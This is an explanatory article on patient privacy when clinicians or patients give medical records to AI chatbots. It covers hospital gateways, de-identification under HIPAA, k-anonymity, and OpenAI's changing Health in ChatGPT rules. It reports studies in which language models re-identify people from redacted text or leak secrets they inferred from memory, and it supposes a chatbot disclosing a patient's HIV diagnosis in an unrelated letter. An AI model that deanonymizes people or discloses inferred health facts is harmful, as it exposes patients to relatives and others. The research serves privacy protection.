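A hospital could fairly object that the rule puts it under suspicion. Its staff log in under a contract to ask clinical questions, and it may have chosen ZDR so that it could tell patients that nobody outside keeps their records. But an attacker could steal a hospital's login, and software can't recognise a pattern in conversations it has already discarded. Both arguments have force. Anthropic partly concedes the hospital's objection by allowing exceptions. It can authorise ZDR for particular organisations, and it offers EFS, which leaves the safety data with the customer.

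A hospital without an exception can keep ZDR and use less capable models, or accept 30 days of storage. It can also split its work, because Anthropic lets a ZDR customer turn on storage for a single workspace. But that workspace runs on the ordinary API with standard storage, which the BAA doesn't cover, so the ward note shouldn't go there.

### Following a note through a hospital gateway

Many hospitals don't let staff connect directly to a model provider. Instead, they run a gateway, which is software that receives requests from the hospital's own applications and passes them to a model hosted elsewhere. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) describes one such gateway at Stanford in enough detail to follow a patient's note from start to finish.

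The researchers wanted to know whether models could answer ten yes-or-no questions about patients with scarring and inflammation of the lungs, such as whether the patient had been in hospital for breathing problems. They used the latest clinic note for each of 100 patients and asked every question ten times. Each model therefore received each note 100 times, and 12 models took part. For one patient, the copies went to these places:

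| Where the note went | Models | Times sent |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hospital gateway to Microsoft's Azure cloud | Seven from OpenAI | 700 |
| Through a hospital gateway to Amazon's Bedrock service | Two from Anthropic | 200 |
| Directly to Google's Vertex AI service | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 100 |
| To a machine at Stanford | Two open models from OpenAI | 220 |

The last figure includes an extra question about the type of lung disease, which only the open models answered. A research project involves far more repeated questions than a clinician's work does, but the routes would be the same for a single question on a ward.

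Chen and colleagues used software to find and remove names, dates of birth and record numbers before sending anything. This was an extra precaution and did not fully de-identify the notes. They relied on BAAs with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for permission to send the rest. The same step would leave the HIV diagnosis in the woman's note.

The table also shows why a hospital has to ask who runs the servers as well as who made the model. The requests for OpenAI's models went to Microsoft, and those for Claude went to Amazon. Under Anthropic's current rules, Amazon is the company that handles the data on Bedrock, and Anthropic's own BAA doesn't cover that service. The study doesn't mention agreements with Microsoft or Amazon, though Stanford may well have had them for its gateways. A hospital that copied the design with only the three agreements named in the study could leave most of its requests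 uncovered.

A gateway gives the hospital one place to check logins, remove identifiers and block features that its agreements exclude. But if the gateway logs requests for security, the log becomes another record of the patient's details. A gateway can also hide which model is answering. At Stanford, the researchers requested a model by a general name such as "gpt-4o", the institution managed the exact version, and the response didn't identify that version.

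### Running the model on the hospital's own machines

The Stanford team ran two of its models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, without an outside company. OpenAI has released their weights, so anyone can download and run them. The team used a secured machine with Nvidia H100 processors. The smaller model needed one processor and the larger needed two. OpenAI received none of the notes, so there was nothing for a BAA with OpenAI to cover.

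The local models did as well as the best commercial ones. Three lung specialists averaged 96.2% accuracy, measured against the answers they later agreed on. Seven of the 12 models, including both local ones, did not differ significantly from the specialists. The other five, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, were all commercial and did significantly worse. On the harder question of which lung disease the patient had, the larger local model was right 91.1% of the time and the smaller one 88.0%.

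These results come from one clinic and a narrow task, finding facts in a single note with instructions that a specialist had refined over several rounds. The commercial models date from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't compare local models with the best ones now on sale. A hospital still has good reason to test a local model for extracting facts or drafting routine summaries before it sends notes elsewhere, though the same may not be true for advice on a complicated case.

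Local models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. The team set its models to handle up to 65,536 tokens, or about 160 pages, which is ample for a ward note but not enough for a 500-page chart. The hospital also takes over work that a provider would otherwise do, including security updates, access controls and deciding how long to keep logs. HIPAA or the GDPR still applies to every copy of the patient data on the machine.

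Running a model on the hospital's own computers does not stop a diagnosis from appearing in the wrong letter, because a local model uses the text in its context just as a commercial one does.

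## Does removing names protect the patient?

Removing a patient's name makes her harder to identify, but the details left in the text can still reveal who she is. Her age, illnesses and medicines may together fit only a few people, and a long conversation tends to include more such details. Anyone trying to identify her would also need a copy of the conversation and a way to match it to a named person.

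If the hospital has no approved chatbot, the clinician might delete the woman's name from the note and paste the rest into a personal account. Deleting the name alone is far from enough to meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification. If the hospital had properly de-identified the note, HIPAA wouldn't restrict it, and the chatbot provider wouldn't need to sign a BAA.

### HIPAA's two routes

A hospital can de-identify information in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a specialist has to find that the risk of identification is very small.

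The Safe Harbor list includes names, contact details, record numbers, full-face photographs, and most dates and places. It applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as to her. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, would affect the ward note like this:

| In the note | Under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| The woman's name or initials | Remove |
| Date of birth | Keep only the year, or give her age if she is under 90 |
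| Date of admission | Keep only the year |
| "Potassium 5.9, up from 4.8 on Tuesday" | Keep the values, remove the day |
| Her home town | Remove, but the state can stay |
| Her daughter's name | Remove |
| Her doctor's name | Can usually stay |
| Pneumonia, HIV and her medicines | Can usually stay |
| "Former president of the state university" | Remove |

The last row is an example of "actual knowledge." An occupation isn't one of the listed identifiers, but this one would identify her to almost anyone who also knew her age or state. HHS gives a similar example of a patient who had an unusually large multiple birth that the press reported. Reading studies about re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

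Expert Determination considers the details in combination. The expert must judge whether the risk is very small that the likely recipient could identify someone from the information, alone or with other reasonably available sources, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small", and some experts put an end date on their findings because technology changes. This method works for a research file that an expert can examine before release, but it is poorly suited to a live conversation. Weatherhead and colleagues know of no published method for applying it to each prompt.

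The legal text in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* did not change between 2013 and July 2026. HHS issued a new privacy rule in November 2026, but the main changes listed in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) concern patients' access to records, transfers to health apps and sharing with social care.

### Counting the people who still match

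A quasi-identifier is a detail that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can do so in combination, such as age, marital status or a diagnosis. k-anonymity measures the combined effect. If S₁ is the set of people who match the first detail, S₂ the set who match the second, and so on, then k is the number of people in all of these sets:

k = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ|

Each new detail can only lower k, the number of people who fit the description, or leave it unchanged. When k is 1, only one person fits. Privacy researchers often treat a k below 5 as too small, and the US agency that runs Medicare doesn't publish counts from 1 to 10. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets no universal minimum for de-identification.

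Weatherhead and colleagues simulated how k falls as a clinician describes a patient. They drew 5,000 patients at random from 133,262 artificial records made by Synthea, a program that generates realistic health data. For each patient, they disclosed up to 11 details in the order doctors commonly use: age by decade, sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, main condition, second condition, main medicine, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether they had allergies, and the year of the first visit. After each detail, they counted how many of all 133,262 records still matched. About 73% of the patients had all 11 details, and the rest had 8 to 10.

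By the end, k was below 5 for 79.9% of the patients and below 11 for 86.2%. For 64.6%, nobody else in the records matched. For the typical patient, k fell below 5 at the seventh detail, compared with the eighth in random order and the fourth with the rarest details first. The order did not affect the final k.

Suppose the clinician describes the woman as a widow in her sixties and gives the details over several messages. The figures below are the study's medians, so they apply to a typical patient. Her k would probably fall faster because HIV is uncommon.

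| Message | Details added | Details so far | Median k in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 0 | 133,262 |
| 1 | In her sixties | 1 | About 13,700 |
| 2 | Female, her race and her ethnicity | 4 | Much lower, with a steep drop at ethnicity |
| 3 | Widowed, with pneumonia | 6 | Lower again, with a steep drop at the main condition |
| 4 | HIV | 7 | About 5 |
| 5 | Her main medicine | 8 | Below 5 |

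Between the first detail and the seventh, k fell from about 13,700 to about 5. On average, each of the next six details reduced the number of matching people to a little over a quarter of what it had been (13,700 × 0.27⁶ ≈ 5).

### Why one conversation reveals more than separate questions

"A woman in her sixties with pneumonia" and "a widow taking HIV medicine" each fit many people. When both descriptions appear in one conversation, they are obviously about the same patient, so a reader can look for people who match both. If the clinician sent them from two unconnected accounts, a reader would have no reason to think they described the same person.

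Memory can extend this across conversations. If the app has stored "is treating a woman with pneumonia and HIV", the next conversation about her starts with those details already disclosed. Even with memory off, the provider's records may hold both conversations under the same account. Weatherhead and colleagues didn't simulate multiple conversations, but they expect linking them to make k fall faster.

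Even if each of the clinician's messages meets Safe Harbor by itself, whether the whole conversation does is unsettled. A strict reading would treat a series of compliant messages as compliant, but on another reading, a hospital that knows how the details combine could fail the "actual knowledge" test. The researchers found no official guidance or enforcement action on this point for chatbots. HHS's position on published studies suggests that general awareness of the problem isn't enough to fail the test, but a clinician who realises that the description now fits only one patient in the area would have a weaker claim to compliance.

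### How far the simulation applies to real patients

The records were artificial, which could bias the result in either direction. Synthea records ancestry in fine detail, which probably explains some of the steep drop in group size at ethnicity. A hospital record that notes only whether a patient is Hispanic would narrow the group much less. Real illnesses and treatments also cluster. Many people with diabetes take metformin, so the medicine adds little once the reader knows the diagnosis. But an unusual pair of illnesses could narrow the group more than the simulation suggests.

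The size of the population matters too. If a larger population has the same mix of people, k grows in proportion:

new k = old k × (new population ÷ 133,262)

For a patient whose k was 5 in the study, the results would be as follows. The hospital and the city are invented examples.

| Where the reader has to look | People | Expected k |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's patients in a year | 20,000 | 0.75, so probably nobody but her |
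| The study's records | 133,262 | 5 |
| A large city and its suburbs | 5 million | 188 |
| The United States | 340 million | About 12,800 |

A k of 188 is much safer than 5, but if the conversation continues, three more details would reduce k to about 4 at the study's average rate. The clinician may also accidentally reveal the hospital, for example by signing up with a work email address. The reader then only has to consider that hospital's patients.

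A small k doesn't by itself reveal the patient's name. HHS explains that linking a record to a person takes distinctive data, a second source that contains names, and a way to relate the two. Blood results can be highly distinctive, but few people outside health care have a list of named patients and their potassium levels. The chatbot's provider has the conversation but normally not the hospital's records. Someone who stole the conversation would also need those records, or another source about the patient, to identify them.

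A relative might not need a database to identify the patient. If the daughter saw the de-identified conversation, she could recognise her mother from the pneumonia, the age and the week in hospital, and learn about her HIV. HHS considers Safe Harbor unmet in a similar case, where a researcher would recognise a family member in the data.

Weatherhead and colleagues know of no published case in which anyone re-identified a patient from a clinician's conversation with a chatbot. They attribute this to how new the practice is. The lack of cases could also mean that the risk is low, although victims and hospitals might never find out about a re-identification.

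Even a k well above 1 can fail to protect a secret. If five women match everything a reader knows about the patient, and all five of their records list HIV, the reader learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

### Free-text notes and rare diseases

The simulation used one main diagnosis and one main medicine per patient, with no blood results and no written notes. A real ward note contains much more. It might mention that the woman fell ill on a cruise, keeps parrots and has a son in the navy, and none of these details is on the Safe Harbor list.

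A rare disease can identify a patient with few other details. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of a child with maple syrup urine disease, an inherited disorder in which the body can't break down certain parts of protein. The diagnosis alone might reduce k to 1, though they didn't simulate this case.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 real notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They then trained BERT, an older model, to predict six facts from the remaining text: sex, neighbourhood, type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the month and year of the note. Finally, they searched a database for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

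At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time. Guessing the most common values succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the notes made identification about 37 times more likely. The rate is far below the 64.6% of patients who were unique in the simulation, largely because Weatherhead and colleagues counted matches for details the reader already knew. The model in New York had to guess its six facts, and the search didn't use the patient's diagnosis.

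Removing the identifiers did little to hide where patients lived. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 at predicting the neighbourhood from complete notes, 0.78 from notes without identifiers, and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone.

Jiang and colleagues extrapolate their rate to more than 800,000 people in US cities. This is hard to justify because more people would match each set of guesses in a larger population. They also assume that the attacker has a database of all the patients. On the other hand, an attacker who had a newer model, or who knew something about the patient from social media, might do better.

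### Language models that search for a name

Until recently, identifying the person behind an anonymous text took a skilled person hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used a model with web search to do it for $1 to $4 a person. They removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, an online technology forum. The model correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for most of the others. All of these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were easier to find than most people. In a test on real, partly redacted interviews, the model appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research.

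*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person with public web pages. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Among 1,250 real anonymised interviews, the researchers could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. The share of people at risk therefore depends heavily on how much information about them is already public.

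A ward patient usually has no web page that lists her admissions, so these rates don't apply to medical notes. They are more relevant to a patient who has described her illness on a blog or fundraising page, or whose accident was in the news. The clinician may not know that such a page exists.

### Secrets that emerge from several conversations

Combining conversations can also reveal a fact that isn't stated in any of them. Suppose the clinician mentions in one chat that the woman in bed 12 has a daughter called Anna, and asks in another when the patient in bed 12 should take dolutegravir, a drug for HIV. The clinician doesn't say in either chat that Anna's mother has HIV, but a chatbot that remembers both could infer it and mention it in a letter to Anna.

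*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this problem called MemJoin. It has 288 artificial cases, each with several conversations that together reveal something sensitive about the user. In one case, the user mentions a payment date and a scheme with an obscure name, and another conversation includes an explanation that the scheme is for people behind on their rent. The user later asks for a message to a letting office about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need to mention the arrears.

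The researchers ran the cases through six memory systems and had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, write each answer three times. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the whole secret and tied it to the user. Disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full text of all earlier conversations, and zero when it received no history.

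Memory lowered the disclosure rate partly by losing information. One system kept all the necessary facts in only 60% of trials. But memory also caused new disclosures. In 15 of the 40 cases where a system called A-Mem led to a disclosure, the model had not revealed the information when given the full conversations.

The cases were artificial, other models graded the answers, and the secrets belonged to the user rather than a patient. The model had also been told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need, so the rates might be higher without that instruction.

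### Tools that strip identifiers before sending

The Stanford team removed identifiers from its notes before sending them out. The better tools for this find identifiers almost as well as clinicians do, though some small language models delete too much or invent text. But even a tool that caught every identifier would leave the quasi-identifiers in place. If it checked each message separately, it would also miss the fall in k over the conversation.

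Removing names had little effect in Wen and Li's test. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. A clinician could safely change the patient's home town, but changing her potassium from 5.9 to 5.2 could lead to the wrong advice.

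Yang and colleagues measured what such changes cost. These are their results with A-Mem:

| Remedy | Cases with a disclosure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% |
| Masking or generalising personal details | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% |
| Removing names and codes that link memories | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% |
| A second model that edits the answer | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% |

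Masking stopped the disclosures but also removed what the model needed for the task. Removing the links between memories preserved most of the model's usefulness, although it refused all or part of a request about twice as often. On the ward, this would mean giving the patient a different label in each conversation, so that "bed 12" didn't link the conversations. The editing model did best, but it had information about what each task allowed the answer to reveal, which a real product would have to work out. It also edits the answer, so the provider has already received the patient's details.

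Weatherhead and colleagues suggest software that calculates k as the clinician types and warns when it gets too low. The warnings might be so frequent that clinicians ignore them, or might discourage clinicians from giving details the chatbot needs. In the meantime, the clinician can leave out whatever the question doesn't require. Checking a dose may require the woman's kidney function, weight and other medicines, but not her ethnicity or the fact that she is a widow. At the study's average rate, omitting two details would leave k at about 70 instead of 5.

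## What protects people who give a chatbot their own medical records?

In the United States, people who give a consumer chatbot their own medical records depend mostly on the company's promises. HIPAA protects the hospital's copy of a record, but usually not the copy the patient hands over. Consumer protection law and some state laws can hold a company to its promises, and European law gives more protection. A US company can still change its rules for the future, as OpenAI did three times in 2026 for medical records connected to ChatGPT.

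### Why HIPAA doesn't follow the record

HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. If the woman from the ward signs in to her hospital's patient portal and connects her record to ChatGPT, OpenAI is working for her, not for the hospital. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Harvard Law Today that the patient herself moves the information from the protected system to a company outside it. OpenAI also tells users, on its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products.

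HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy, so staff can't show it to the patient's daughter without a proper reason. But if OpenAI exposed the copy the patient gave its chatbot, the US health department couldn't use HIPAA to penalise the company.

### The laws that do apply

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks the promises in its privacy notice, but the company mostly decides what to promise. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, told The Record in January that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", and that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. This slightly overstates the risk, because the FTC has brought cases against companies that applied new terms to data they had collected under old ones. Cohen says some companies, including the genetic testing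 company 23andMe, have tried this anyway.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule. It covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and that the person controls. If someone obtains identifiable data from such a record without permission, or the company itself shares the data without permission, for example with an advertiser, the company must tell the people affected within 60 days. The rule therefore only gives people notice after their data has been disclosed. A ChatGPT account connected to a hospital and to Apple Health appears to fit the definition, but a diagnosis typed into an ordinary chat fits it less obviously.

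Some states go further. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, names Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar law in Nevada. In Washington, a company needs consent to collect health data beyond what its service requires, and separate consent to share it. People can also demand deletion and sue. In Nevada, only the state can enforce the law. Other states protect health data through general privacy laws or hardly at all, so the woman's rights could change if she moved to another state.

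In Europe, the GDPR applies to medical records no matter who holds them. A company that uses a patient's record for its own purposes generally needs her explicit consent. She can withdraw that consent, and she can ask the company for a copy of her data or ask it to erase the data. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its January test, and Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* attributes this to the extra compliance work in those places. The July launch covered only the US. The GDPR still protects a patient in Berlin who uploads a PDF of her record to an ordinary chat.

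### What Health in ChatGPT connects

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, for a small group of testers. It opened a redesigned version, Health in ChatGPT, to US adults on July 23. Users can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, One Medical (a chain of doctors' practices) and Function Health (a lab testing company). The November notice adds Android Health Connect. ChatGPT can then use diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and measurements such as heart rate. Users can also enter their conditions, medicines and family history.

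The rules changed several times within the year:

| | January 7 | July 23 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in a separate Health space | In any chat | None |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in the Health space | Can personalise any future chat when memory is on | None |
| Permission to use the records | Given when the user connects a source | ChatGPT asks each time by default | From September 14, new connections skip the question for most uses |
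| Training on conversations that use the records | No | No, whatever the user's settings | From November 19, possible, depending on the user's settings |

### How a diagnosis can now reach an unrelated chat

In January, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), a health conversation could draw on ordinary chats, for example to take account of a recent move, but health information and memories would "never flow back" to them.

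Suppose the woman connects her record in December and asks whether she can take an antacid. Some antacids stop the body from absorbing dolutegravir, her HIV drug, so a good answer has to mention the drug. The next week she asks for a letter to her landlord about the boiler. Under the January design, ChatGPT could not have used her record or her health memories in that chat. Now it can get her diagnosis from either the connected record or a memory from the antacid conversation, such as "takes dolutegravir for HIV".

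OpenAI says it doesn't create memories directly from the synced records. That restriction keeps a whole chart from being saved to memory, but it gives little protection to any fact the user asks about. An answer based on the record repeats part of it, and OpenAI can create memories from that conversation.

ChatGPT is supposed to use connected data only when it is relevant, so the letter about the boiler should contain no health details. Models sometimes misjudge relevance, as the memory experiments showed, and OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens with this feature. OpenAI has added a check before ChatGPT sends health information through another connected app, such as an email account. That check wouldn't cover a letter that the woman copies and posts herself.

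OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains why the company gave up the separate space. Among people with access to it, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, and OpenAI concluded that moving to another space was an unnecessary step. Its example is someone looking for a restaurant who wants ChatGPT to take an allergy into account. This is a fair reason to let ordinary chats use connected records, but a weaker reason to mix the memories, since OpenAI could have let a chat consult the allergy list without storing anything new.

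The woman can restore most of the separation herself, but she needs more than one setting:

- Under Settings, Plugins, Health, she can choose "Always ask", so that ChatGPT requests permission before it uses the record.
- She can keep health conversations in a project with project-only memory. This contains the memories, but ChatGPT could still consult the record from a chat outside the project if the permission allows it.
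- She can ask about her record in a personalised temporary chat, which can use the Health plugin but creates no memories.

People who tested the January version still have their old health chats in a project that keeps the original separation, but anything they ask through the new Health tab follows the new rules.

### Training and disconnection

In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on connected records or on conversations that use them, "regardless of the model-training setting". Under the November notice, OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced records, but it may now train on conversations that refer to them and on "content derived from" them if the user's settings allow it. For personal accounts, that setting is on by default (The AI Downside, *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default*, 2026).

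So if a user connected a record in August and never changed the training setting, their conversations about it were excluded from training then but may be included now. The antacid conversation names both the drug and the disease, so leaving the hospital's file out of training does not protect those details. It is unclear whether the change applies to conversations from before November 19. Turning off model improvement under Data Controls keeps later ones out of training.

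The promise about advertising has narrowed in the same way. In July, it covered connected data and the conversations that use it, but by November it mentioned only the synced data. The notice no longer rules out targeting advertisements using health conversations, though this doesn't show that OpenAI does so. In January, a critic in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* had wanted the separation between health data and other memories to be "airtight" because OpenAI was moving towards advertising.

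Users can disconnect a source at any time. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page from the autumn, says the company then deletes the synced data within 30 days, but conversations and memories stay until the user deletes them. If the woman disconnects her hospital on December 10, the hospital's file should be gone by January 9. But "Takes dolutegravir for HIV" could still reappear in February unless she has deleted both the memory and the antacid conversation.

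### Claude's health connections

Anthropic launched a competing product four days after OpenAI's announcement. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Claude users can also connect medical records and wellness data. If Claude's usual opt-in rule for health memories also applies to conversations about connected records, Claude would not save a memory of the antacid conversation by default, but a search of past chats could still find it.

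### Better answers against weaker protection

Supporters argue that a chatbot gives better answers when it knows the patient's history. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters in January that ChatGPT can "put every question in the context of your entire medical history". In OpenAI's July announcement, a user called Blake, who has several overlapping conditions, describes turning scattered records into a timeline to share with a physical therapist. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but people do need this kind of help. Cohen, who warns about the risks, also points to the cost of American health care, the shortage of primary care doctors and the long waits. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*).

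The antacid question is a good argument for this side. Without the record, the woman would have to remember to mention dolutegravir, and a patient who didn't know that it interacts with antacids might not think to do so.

No one knows how much a full record improves answers in general. Cohen knows of no study of people who upload their entire record, and he doubts that more is always better. A doctor who refers a patient with a breast lump sends the scans and relevant history but leaves out a psychiatric note from ten years ago. This protects the patient's privacy and helps the specialist focus. Uploading a record also passes on its errors and prejudices. Cohen gives the example of a Black patient in agony from sickle cell disease who is described as drug-seeking in a triage note. An experienced clinician may recognize the prejudice, but a model might treat the description as fact.

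The US has no general privacy law, so each company sets its own rules for health data. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, told Axios that poor rules can put sensitive health information "in real danger". OpenAI's notice allows it to disclose data to meet a legal obligation, which Axios notes could include a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. This risk is especially serious for someone who has asked about an abortion or gender-affirming care in a state that restricts it.

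Courts can get hospital records too, but HIPAA sets conditions. A hospital that receives a subpoena for records in a lawsuit generally needs a judge's order, or evidence that the other side has tried to notify the patient or to obtain a protective order, before releasing them. HIPAA sets no such condition for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a legal privilege for sensitive health and legal conversations, like the one that protects what people tell a lawyer.

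A sensible middle course follows from Cohen's point about referrals. For the antacid question, the woman could type the names of her medicines into a temporary chat without connecting her records. Someone with six specialists and a decade of test results would gain much more from connecting their records, but would also have more to lose.

### Shared phones and accounts

The person most likely to learn that the woman on the ward has HIV is someone at home. Suppose her daughter borrows her tablet, with ChatGPT still signed in, and asks which supplement would help her mother recover from pneumonia. Calcium and iron can interfere with dolutegravir, her mother's HIV drug, so a careful answer would include a warning about it. The warning would be right for the mother, but it would reveal the drug to her daughter, because ChatGPT has no reliable way to tell who is typing.

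Using a separate account for each person keeps the chatbot's memories of them apart. Since October 30, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the phone app has let people stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own chats and memory. But people can switch accounts without signing out, so anyone holding the unlocked phone may be able to open the other account.

OpenAI's other controls give only partial protection. Locked chats hide a conversation behind a four-digit PIN but leave existing memories in place. The security history lists the time, device and approximate location of each sign-in. It could reveal that a relative signed in on another device, but presumably not that one picked up a tablet that was already signed in. Voice conversations could also reveal health details, because Health works with ChatGPT's voice mode and, since August, text from a live voice conversation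 can appear on an iPhone's lock screen.

Some users also manage someone else's records, as when a daughter looks after her mother's. OpenAI tells users to connect only their own records. For another person's, it recommends a separate account, or a project with project-only memory and uploaded files. Otherwise ChatGPT might apply the mother's diagnosis to the daughter.

Parents can turn Health off for a teenager's linked account, which disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data. The teenager's existing chats remain.

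### What patients understand

About a quarter of Americans say they have turned to a chatbot for medical advice, according to Harvard Law Today. No survey seems to have measured how many of them know that HIPAA usually doesn't apply. In Cohen's informed opinion, many people share records "with their eyes closed" to the legal issues.

A reporter for The Verge found that many people confused ChatGPT Health with ChatGPT for Healthcare, the hospital product that OpenAI announced a day later. The mistake matters because only the hospital product comes with a business associate agreement (BAA). These people were the reporter's own contacts, so the confusion could be more or less common among patients.

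OpenAI's usage figures are sometimes a poor guide to what people want. When the company stopped asking permission each time, it noted that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow access without being asked. Some had surely weighed the choice, but others may have wanted the prompts to go away. The earlier figure, that most health conversations took place outside the protected space, could mean that users didn't value the protection or that they didn't know what it did. Yana Welinder, head of AI at the software company Amplitude, did welcome a "dedicated space" in January, because her health questions had been mixed up with everything else she used ChatGPT for.

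b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* argues that informed consent protects users, because they choose which data to connect after learning how ChatGPT will use it. The company supplied the medical records connection for the January version, so it has an interest in the argument. Consent of this kind also describes the rules on the day the user connects. Someone who read OpenAI's July announcement carefully and remembered it perfectly would now be wrong about training.
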